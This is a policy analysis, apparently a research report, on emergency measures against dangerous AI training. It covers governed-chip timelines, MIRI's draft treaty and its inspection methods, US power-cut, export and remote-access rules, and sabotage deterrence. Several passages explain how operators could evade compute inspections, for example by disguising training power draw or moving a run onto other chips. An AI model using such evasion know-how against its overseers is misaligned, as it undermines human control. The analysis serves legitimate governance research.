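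The factory could keep producing chips during those final tests, which would bring widespread use forward by up to three months. If all new accelerators were governed and total computing power doubled every ten months, three months of production would make up 19% of the world's computing power by the end of the tests. But if the testers found a flaw in the silicon, all of those chips would have it. Companies already take a milder form of this risk. Nvidia, for example, says in its filing that it builds products ahead of expected demand.

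AI can help too. Engineers use it to arrange circuits on a chip, write the code that describes them and search that code for errors. The guarantee processor suits these tools well because it is small and its design can be public. Even if AI halved the design work, so that 20 people could finish in nine months instead of 18, governments would still need 12 months to agree on a standard, and engineers can't finish the design before they know what the standard requires. AI might save more time in verification, but rival governments would have to check an AI-written design as carefully as any other, and attackers can use the same tools to look for weaknesses.

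Some steps would barely change. Even a priority lot takes many weeks, because most layers of a chip can't be made until the one below is finished. Advanced accelerators also need stacks of fast memory, which very few companies make, and priority at the chip factory is of little use without them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected a shortage of this memory to limit Huawei's production of AI chips even though Huawei could make millions of them. A shortage would also slow the replacement of old chips by reducing the number of new ones.

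### A normal and an urgent schedule

The table applies these shortcuts to a new governed chip. The urgent durations are assumptions, and they depend on everything going well.

| Stage | Normal (months) | Urgent (months) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | 6 | None |
| Standard | 12 | 0 | Runs alongside design |
| Design | 18 | 12 | Extra teams, AI tools and existing security blocks |
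| Verification | 6 | 4 | AI helps search for errors |
| Tape-out | 1 | 1 | None |
| Fabrication | 4 | 3 | Priority lots |
| Packaging | 1 | 1 | None, provided memory is available |
| Security testing | 6 | 3 | Testers start on mock-ups during design |
| Shipment | 2 | 2 | None |
| Time to first chips in use | 56 | 32 | |
| Replacement of old chips | 32–47 | 29–44 | Production continues during final tests |
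| Total | 88–103 | 61–76 | |

A program that started in January 2027 would have its first chips in use in September 2029 instead of September 2031. Old chips would stop mattering much in 2032 or 2033 instead of 2034 or 2035.

The simpler crash program in the previous section also reached its first chips after 32 months, but only by shipping them before security testing was finished. With the shortcuts specific to chips, a manufacturer could spend three months testing finished devices and still ship on the same date. Half of the 24 months saved comes from starting the design before governments agree on a standard. Changes at the factory can't provide that saving, and engineers would lose much of it if the final standard differed from what they expected.

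If the final tests found a flaw in the silicon, repeating the steps from tape-out to testing would add eight months, even with priority at the factory. The first chips would then arrive after 40 months, plus any time needed to correct the design.

A capability jump seems likely to come with at most nine months' warning. If the program began on the day of the warning, its first chips would arrive 23 months too late, and replacing enough of the old ones would take at least another 29 months. A cut to link speeds like the A800's could be ready within nine months, but it would apply only to new chips, and accelerators already in data centers would keep their full speed.

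## A draft treaty that works with existing chips

With nine months' warning or less, a government would have to control the chips already in data centers as they are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that could begin this way in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The four researchers, who work at MIRI, want to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. Their plan relies on inspectors at first and on special hardware only later.

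The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto any major decision. A technical body under them would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the detailed rules. The two countries would also continue to monitor each other with satellites and spies. The researchers acknowledge that neither government wants such a treaty yet.

### Limits on training and research

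The draft's main limit is on the total number of operations used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations, because in mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24, many of them free to download.

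These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the maximum, and it was only near the frontier in 2025. The researchers chose a low number because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They call their figures best guesses. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once for 30 days, and both governments would have to agree to keep the change after that. A new warning could therefore lead to a stricter rule the same day, while redesigning a chip would take longer.

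A limit on operations would not stay effective for long if researchers kept finding ways to do more with each one. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on faster AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

To check compliance with the research ban, governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments could keep track of that many people, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be hard to detect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about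 an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem but leaves open which research governments should ban.

### Finding and gathering the chips

Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be at a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24, so a banned run on a smaller cluster would be impractical.

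Large data centers would stay where they are, under their current owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since someone might otherwise repair them in secret.

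An appendix to the draft gives a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The last column of the table shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to reach the 10^24 limit.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
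| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in the group could finish a banned run, but larger clusters could finish much sooner. A cluster with 900 chips would need only 13 days, and the authorities might not find it until day 100. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's own text, which allows 120 days for every cluster above the limit. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters, since the researchers expect those with under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. However, most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so inspectors could be monitoring most of them within days.

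Officials would look for the rest using sales records, interviews with technicians and inspections of buildings that use unusual amounts of power. Inspectors from other countries would accompany them, because neither China nor the United States would trust the other's count alone. Sales records have gaps. For example, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

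New chips are easier to track. In his talk, Scher guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to a registered site and monitor the production of the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap each year's production, so that no country built up a stock of chips and then left the treaty.

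### What inspectors could learn from ordinary chips

Inspectors would first count the chips, compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the register, and look for signs of tampering. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods compares these visits to inspections under START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A count shows that the declared chips were there that day, but not whether undeclared chips exist or what any of the chips were computing.

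Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To cover the time between visits, inspectors could seal the servers, point cameras at them and watch the exits, so that an operator could not remove or rewire chips unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But a camera shows only that a server is there and running, not what it is computing. From outside, inspectors can easily verify only that a chip is switched off, because it then draws no power. The draft's fallback is to switch chips off wherever inspectors cannot tell how an operator is using them.

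Inspectors could learn more from limits on the network, because a large training run needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions in text does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them later, without ever seeing the operator's code. This would be good evidence that the groups were not working together on one large run.

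Slowing the connections between groups of chips would not show inspectors what each group was doing alone. By the draft's figures, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations on their own in about three months. Inspectors would need smaller groups or a second kind of check to enforce a limit that low. Slow connections might also prevent permitted models from producing images or video.

Inspectors could also record the traffic between a data center and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would keep a record both sides could trust and check later. The design is still schematic, and other methods would have to determine whether the recorded work was legal.

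Power use is another clue to whether chips are training a model, because training usually keeps them busier. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering questions uses 20%. A government could disguise training by running it at 20%, and the only drawback would be that the run took twice as long. To make this harder, inspectors could look at the code once, record the power pattern of a permitted task and then watch for departures from it. The false alarms in Kimpson's test suggest that using this method across a whole country would create a lot of work. Inspectors would need to see code again for each new kind of task. Those who had seen it might have to live at the site for a while, with limited contact with their own government.

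In the most informative method, the operator logs everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun random pieces of that work on other machines. If the results match, the operator probably did what it declared. The method can confirm nearly any detail of a job, but it requires a data center that both countries trust not to leak the code or the model, and no such data center exists.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that the log left out no significant amount of chip time. A site with 10,000 H100s could do a banned run in 1.2 days, or 4% of a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip time to rule one out. At a site with 100,000 chips, the figure would be 99.6%. Inspectors could do this by sampling. If an operator had falsified 0.4% of its log, and no false entry could pass the test, rerunning 750 random pieces of the logged work would expose it about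 95% of the time. Building the trusted data center would be much harder than the sampling.

### What could start at once and what needs early work

The table sorts these measures by how soon governments could use them, based mostly on Scher and Thiergart's judgments from late 2024.

| Readiness | Measure | What governments would still need |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Visits and counts at known sites | Permission to enter |
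| At once | Cameras and seals | Agreement on who installs and watches them |
| At once | Interviews and whistleblower programs | Legal protection and asylum for informants |
| At once | Switching chips off | Someone to confirm it |
| After some engineering | Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| After some engineering | Power patterns | Up to two years of development, many sensors and brief access to code |
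| Only with early work | Finding and gathering existing chips | Records of sales and resales, and space in large data centers |
| Only with early work | Tracking new chips | Cooperation along the whole supply chain |
| Only with early work | Repeating declared work | A data center both sides trust, perhaps after years of joint effort |
| Only with early work | Chips that can run models but not train them | At least two years of design and testing, then mass production |
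| Only with early work | Keeping dangerous models inside a few sites | Security against the most capable states, which could take many years |

Scher and Thiergart also put flexHEGs on their list for early work.

Counting chips can start at once, but finding them needs early work because inspectors can count only the chips they know about. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, nobody seemed to be keeping a central record of the millions in use, and each resale makes chips harder to trace. A government could start a register now by requiring large computing companies to report where their chips are. It could also offer universities and small companies tax incentives to keep their chips in large data centers. Neither step requires a treaty or any change to the chips. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where foreign inspectors would be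 least welcome.

The draft's schedule assumes that before day 1, governments have located every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, trained inspectors and prepared sites to receive chips from elsewhere. Day 1 is the day the treaty takes effect, which could be many months after the warning. Without this preparation, even a plan that needs no new chips would have a lead time.

In the first year after that, inspectors would go to the largest data centers on day 1, and officials would finish registering clusters of more than 100 chips by about day 100. The rest of the year would be spent moving small clusters and searching for the smallest ones. Gathering chips could take longer than finding them, because some of the data centers receiving them might need to expand first.

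The draft does not say how many inspectors all this would take, but it mentions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that ratio, 200 registered sites would need 400 inspectors. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty day and night would take about ten people per site, allowing for leave, or 2,000 in all, plus staff to escort shipments and monitor factories. The number of sites is a guess. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, but most data centers have no AI chips.

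A few thousand inspectors is a small number for two large governments, but they would have to understand AI hardware and be acceptable to both sides, so recruiting them in the weeks after a warning would be difficult. Training them early would cost little and would not commit either government to a pause.

### Whether it would be enough

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated the claim in July, when they published the draft under the same title in conference proceedings.

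Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, seem to disagree, although Scher is one of them. They judge that countries could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Different assumptions probably explain much of the disagreement. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even if the rules covered the most secret military uses of AI, while the draft treaty gives inspectors physical access and shuts down whatever they cannot verify. Both judgments could be right if the treaty could stop dangerous training today, but only by also turning off many harmless chips. In his talk, Scher said of methods for checking how chips are used, "We're not totally sure what to do."

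The claim is also weaker than it was in August 2025, when the researchers thought countries could safely keep running existing models because these were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, explains that if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, inspectors would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. Mythos and its successors have brought that situation closer. Slow connections and power readings would help little with monitoring use, because they are meant to distinguish training from use, and a model planning a cyberattack may look much like one fixing software.

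A government could hide chips from the other parties to the treaty. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 operations in less than three days. The draft includes several overlapping ways to catch cheaters, including sales records, spies and rewards for whistleblowers such as asylum. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, which would look suspicious but wouldn't prove cheating.

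Inspections could also expose military and commercial secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data from a training site and lets sensitive facilities have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. This might make the treaty acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but it would weaken inspection where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

Critics might also object that civilians would lose some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's AI systems, and that the technical body could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools. They accept that the world would give up the benefits of more capable general models, and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. But they think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks, and that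 a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Readers who think the risk of extinction is much smaller will find this reply less convincing.

Progress in training methods may be the most serious problem. If these methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the computing power needed to catch up with an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 per year. After less than a year at that rate, a single chip could do the work of the original 16. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

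The researchers think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible, and they write that without the treaty's ban on research, governments would eventually have to do it. The plan's long-term success therefore depends on that ban, which is the hardest of its rules to verify.

Countries outside the treaty could also continue the race. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect such projects. This seems plausible while so few factories make the chips, but would become less plausible if production spread.

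Even a treaty that everyone obeyed at first might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause between two rivals, in which computing power keeps growing while the most advanced AI stands still. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In one example, both countries have good reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. If they also do safety research together and can verify it, the period grows to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions. A cap on chip production, which the draft treaty allows, should lengthen the period.

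Even 18.9 months might be long enough to develop and install a retrofit, by the more optimistic estimates. Under the draft, the technical body is to develop better monitoring hardware once the treaty is in force, but engineers who started then would have to finish before the countries no longer had reasons to cooperate.

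## Power cuts, export bans and sabotage as emergency measures

MIRI's draft treaty cannot take effect until the United States and China agree to it. A government that fears a model now in training may not have time to negotiate, but it can act alone against the sites, companies and power lines within its reach. Most of these measures are blunt, because officials can tell whether a chip is running much more easily than they can tell what it is running.

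### What one government can order

Congress has never passed a law for stopping a training run, so a US president would have to adapt powers written for other emergencies. The Defense Production Act, which Congress must periodically renew, lets the president direct companies' materials, services and facilities toward national defense. Presidents normally use it to increase production, and a court might not accept its use to shut down a data center. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. An eight-week shutdown would still interrupt a training run that needs months.

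Cutting the electricity is physically simpler, since a utility can disconnect a large customer in minutes. But federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep the grid running, and orders to protect it from an attack expire after 15 days unless the president renews them. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator reduce their power when blackouts threaten. The same equipment could stop a training run, although the law doesn't authorize anyone to use it for that. Many data centers have diesel generators, and some have their own gas turbines, so officials might have to visit the site as well as call the utility. Even a few hours of backup power could matter, since by the draft treaty's figures a site with 100,000 H100s needs less than three hours to do 10^24 operations.

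| Measure | Legal power in the United States | Speed | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order sites to stop | Defense Production Act, untested for this use | Hours or days, if companies obey | Training and services at known sites | Hidden and foreign sites |
| Cut electricity | State utility rules and limited federal emergency powers | Minutes to days | Everything that needs the grid | Sites with their own generators |
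| Suspend cloud access | Export controls; perhaps the Communications Act in a threat of war | Days | Outside users | The developer's own use |
| Halt chip exports | Export Control Reform Act | The same day | New chips for rivals | Chips already abroad, smuggled or made there |
| Halt chip production | Export rules that reach foreign factories | Days to order, months to affect supply | Growth in computing power | Every existing chip |
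| Ban new data centers | An act of Congress, or local zoning | Weeks locally, much longer nationally | Sites not yet built | Existing sites and those abroad |
| Threaten or sabotage a rival's sites | The president's military and intelligence powers | Hours for a strike, often months to prepare a cyberattack | Foreign projects that spies have found | Hidden sites and copies of models |

Suspending cloud access would stop outsiders from using a dangerous model, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic did in June, but it would not stop the developer's own staff. The Communications Act of 1934 also lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" during a war or a threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet this covers.

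Washington can't halt chip production by itself, since TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. It could use export rules that cover chips made abroad with American technology, or ask Taiwan's government to act. If total computing power doubles every ten months, a ten-month halt would leave the world with half the computing power it would otherwise have had, but still as much as it had when the halt was ordered. To slow a rival's factories, governments can restrict sales of the machines that make chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their own controls, so the measure would take months to work.

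A ban on new data centers is the slowest way to deal with an existing danger, because a site blocked today would not have opened for a year or more. It is also the measure most likely to pass for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and began accepting applications again in 2022. Developers built many sites just across the border in Malaysia instead. A ban in one country may therefore do little about AI risk unless its neighbors adopt one too.

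### The November rule on remote access

On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an export rule covering Malaysia and four other countries. Export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data center elsewhere. The new rule is meant to prevent this. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the press release (BIS, 2026).

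The main provision requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that the sender knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. These companies' foreign subsidiaries count too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale the government used for the A100, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

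The rule counts chips together across sites that are networked to work as a single system, so a cloud company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one cluster among several buildings. It also applies if a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already provided more than the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

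A second provision requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The government considers these countries more likely than most to be transit points for chips going to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

The rule can stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster, but it doesn't limit what anyone trains. By the draft treaty's figures, 760 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about 15 days, so a cluster small enough to escape the rule could complete a run that the treaty would ban. A company might also rent through a front company. Location verification would not catch this, because the chips stay where they should be while the user is elsewhere.

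Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a base in Malaysia. He supported better safeguards, but said customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance." The government restricted whole countries because it could not tell from a shipment which chips China would end up using.

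The rule took effect on November 19, four days after its release, and the public has until January 19 to comment. This was fast, but officials had been working on the problem for much longer. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it "long-awaited" before it came out. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would replace the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip licenses, but it formally withdrew that system only in the November rule, 18 months later. Emergency rules have a lead time too, although a government can easily shorten it by drafting them in advance.

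Nvidia said on November 30 that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide, and it urged Congress to write the rule into law. A law would make the restriction more durable, because an agency that can impose a restriction in four days can usually withdraw it almost as quickly.

### An 18-month ban in the defense bill

The AI Overwatch Act would write another restriction into law. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes it as a response to a series of reversals by the Trump administration. In April 2025 the administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier export limits, then allowed them again a few months later. In December it allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. A rule in January capped shipments of each chip at half its American sales, which would still have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

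The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. This version would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license for chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, if the buyer was in China or another "country of concern." It would also cover new chips just below that level, to keep Nvidia from repeating what it had done with the H20. For the H200, the department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a sale, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it.

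Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) dates to April 30. In July it became part of the Senate's annual defense bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the measure would extend the administration's existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. Chow (2026) reported China's objections on July 17 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

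On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach them to the final defense bill. The version Faisal describes would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. As of December 5, 2026, the ban is not law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban's chances look good, but the final text could still change.

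The ban would stop few sales that are legal today, since the administration already prohibits Blackwell exports to China and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there. It would mainly prevent the administration from lifting that prohibition for a year and a half. The June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. But Congress is much slower, and more than ten months have passed since the House committee's vote.

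The review of other chip sales would probably be weaker than it sounds. It is modeled on a procedure for arms sales under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s. None has blocked a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

A ban that began in January 2027 could end in July 2028, a few months before even an easy retrofit begun at the end of 2026 would be ready. It would not affect the chips China already has, makes itself or smuggles in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in a Senate hearing on December 3 that smuggling happens. American companies could also keep training any models they wanted. The ban might slow a rival, which could make it easier for the United States to slow down too, but it would not force anyone to slow down.

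### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that wants to stop a foreign AI project, rather than deny it new chips, might threaten to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI.

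Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of its creation, everyone may be in danger. The state could begin with spying, go on to hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data center. If each side expects the other to do this, neither has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think major powers are already roughly in this position because data centers are so easy to damage.

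They recommend making the threat more stable. Governments should explain in advance which steps they would take and in what order, so that a small cyberattack does not look like the start of a war. Companies should build large data centers far from cities. Rivals could also agree to inspections, to reassure each other that ordinary projects are not bids for dominance.

One objection is that a state may not see the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state watching the usual signs, such as chips and large data centers, could miss a breakthrough in methods or mistake a harmless project for a threat. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information. They argued that leading AI companies have many employees and imperfect security, so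 a determined intelligence service has a good chance of learning what they are doing.

That chance might still be too low. Suppose spies had a 70% chance of noticing a secret project in time, and sabotage then had a 60% chance of stopping it. The project would have a 42% chance of being stopped. Leaders who expect it to give them lasting control of the world may accept that risk, especially if they think the other side is trying the same thing. The threat works better against a government that would be content for nobody to win the race.

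Sabotage might also only delay a project, since its owners could keep copies of the model elsewhere, spread the chips among several sites or move them underground. Supporters of MAIM can answer that hardened sites take years to build and are visible during construction, and that a delay might be enough to start negotiations. But a state that sees such sites being built may feel that it has to attack before they are finished. Nuclear deterrence creates less pressure to attack early, because each side can wait to be attacked and still retaliate. Under MAIM, states have an incentive to act before it is too late, without knowing exactly when that will be.

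The most serious objection is that a strike on a data center could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on smaller steps first, and governments may be tempted to sabotage each other's projects with or without a written doctrine. This is a good argument for discussing limits with rivals. But sabotage looks like a poor emergency measure for a government with a few weeks' notice. Hackers often need months to get into a well-defended system, and a rival could easily misread a threat it first hears in the middle of a crisis.

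### What it costs to stop everything

Suppose an American site has 100,000 H100s. Typically, 40,000 are training a new model and 60,000 are answering questions for hospitals, banks, programmers and the public. The operator moves chips between the two tasks as demand changes. After a warning, the government wants to stop the training without interrupting the services.

The operator offers to switch off 40,000 chips, and inspectors can confirm that they draw no power. But the operator could then move the training run to 20,000 of the remaining chips, where it would continue at about half its earlier speed. Customers would get slower answers, which the operator could blame on the shutdown. To be sure the site could not do 10^24 operations within a month, inspectors would have to leave no more than about 390 chips running, so the government closes the whole site.

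If an hour of one chip's time is worth $2, the closure costs $4.8 million a day, of which $2.9 million is for services nobody wanted to stop. For every $1 of training the government halts, it also halts $1.50 of ordinary services. Over the 27-month shortfall in the first section's example, this one site would lose about $2.4 billion in ordinary services. Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for the cost of developing flexHEGs is $100 million, which is about the value of the ordinary services the site would lose in 35 days.

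These figures are invented, and the price of chip time only roughly measures the loss. The loss would be smaller if one site closed, because customers could move to others. If every large site closed at once, customers could not switch, and a hospital that depended on an AI system might lose far more than it had paid for the system.

Companies could reduce this disruption in advance by keeping training and services in separate buildings with separate power lines. A government could then cut power to the training building and limit the service building to slow connections between chips, which would rule out large training runs there but not small ones. The company could no longer use idle service chips for training at night, so it would need more chips for the same work. That may be why a company would not separate the two unless paid or ordered to.

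### Whether bluntness is a weakness

A leader whose only tool is this expensive has a reason to wait. Suppose closing all large AI sites would cost $60 billion and prevent a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. Closing them is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 3%. A tool that stopped only dangerous training and cost $6 billion would be worth using above 0.3%. If new evidence doubled the estimated chance every two months, a leader who could only close every site would act almost seven months later, when the danger might already have arrived.

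The same leader might also overreact. Officials who have ignored several ambiguous warnings may shut everything down after the next one because they have no smaller step to take. The June order to Anthropic had the effect of such an overreaction, even if it was not intended as one. A costly false alarm can also make voters and legislators harder to persuade when the next warning comes, even if that warning is more reliable.

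However, an expensive measure, such as closing its own data centers, shows a rival that a government is serious, because the government would hardly give up so much as a trick. The rival can partly check the closure from satellite images of cooling equipment, without trusting anyone's chips. With a softer limit that depends on software, the rival might wonder whether the rules had been quietly changed.

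This works better for a shutdown that has happened than for one a leader threatens. A promise to close the data centers when a model crosses some threshold is hard to believe if everybody knows that closing them would cause a recession. Legislators could make the promise more credible by writing the threshold into law, but then a false alarm could close the data centers automatically.

The disruption these measures cause also discourages misuse. If a president closed every data center in the country, voters would notice and companies would sue, whereas officials might use a precise control over chips quietly and often. But this protection disappears when the target is small. Cutting power to one company's site does the country little harm, and a president could do it to punish a critic or help a competitor. Opponents of governed chips who worry about concentrated power should also worry about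 this, because power companies can already cut off a site's electricity.

Expiry dates offer some protection against this kind of abuse. The 15-day limit on federal orders to protect the grid forces a president to justify each extension, and a similar limit could apply to orders closing data centers. But a rival would have less reason to match a shutdown that might end in two weeks.

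## Agreements drafted before a crisis: the Kigali Amendment

A two-week emergency shutdown is too short to negotiate a treaty, but it might be long enough for governments to adopt one that diplomats have already drafted. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), proposes drafting such agreements for AI in advance. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, an agreement to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments adopted it in October 2016, seven years after two island states first proposed it.

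The amendment shows that governments can adopt a proposal years after it was first made, once adoption becomes politically possible. It is weaker evidence about crises, because no crisis came just before it, and about chips, because companies already had substitutes for many uses of HFCs.

### Why ready proposals have an advantage

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in the 1980s. He described three mostly independent streams. In the first, problems compete for officials' attention. In the second, specialists revise proposals for years or decades until enough people find them acceptable. The third is politics, where elections, public opinion and interest groups change what officials want to do. A major policy can pass when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and officials have a motive to adopt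 it at the same time.

People who want a policy therefore write it first and wait for a suitable problem. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon as saying that once a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch."

Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, studied the disasters that can open a policy window. His "focusing events" are sudden and rare, and they cause harm or reveal that harm is possible. Officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, contrast them with indicators, the statistics that reveal a problem gradually. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention, but they seldom change the law, partly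 because each side promotes its own account of the problem.

Kingdon's theory predicts that a measure will probably miss a policy window unless it is ready when the window opens. Birkland's work suggests that a disaster can let a ready measure pass after opponents have blocked it, though *The World Changed Today* (Birkland 2004) stresses that this does not happen automatically. If no suitable measure is ready, legislators may still pass something. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only give existing agencies more money.

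Cairney explains that a proposal is ready only when it is technically feasible, meaning it could work as intended, and enough people accept it. For governed chips, these conditions could be met years apart, since legislators may accept a requirement long before anyone can manufacture the chips.

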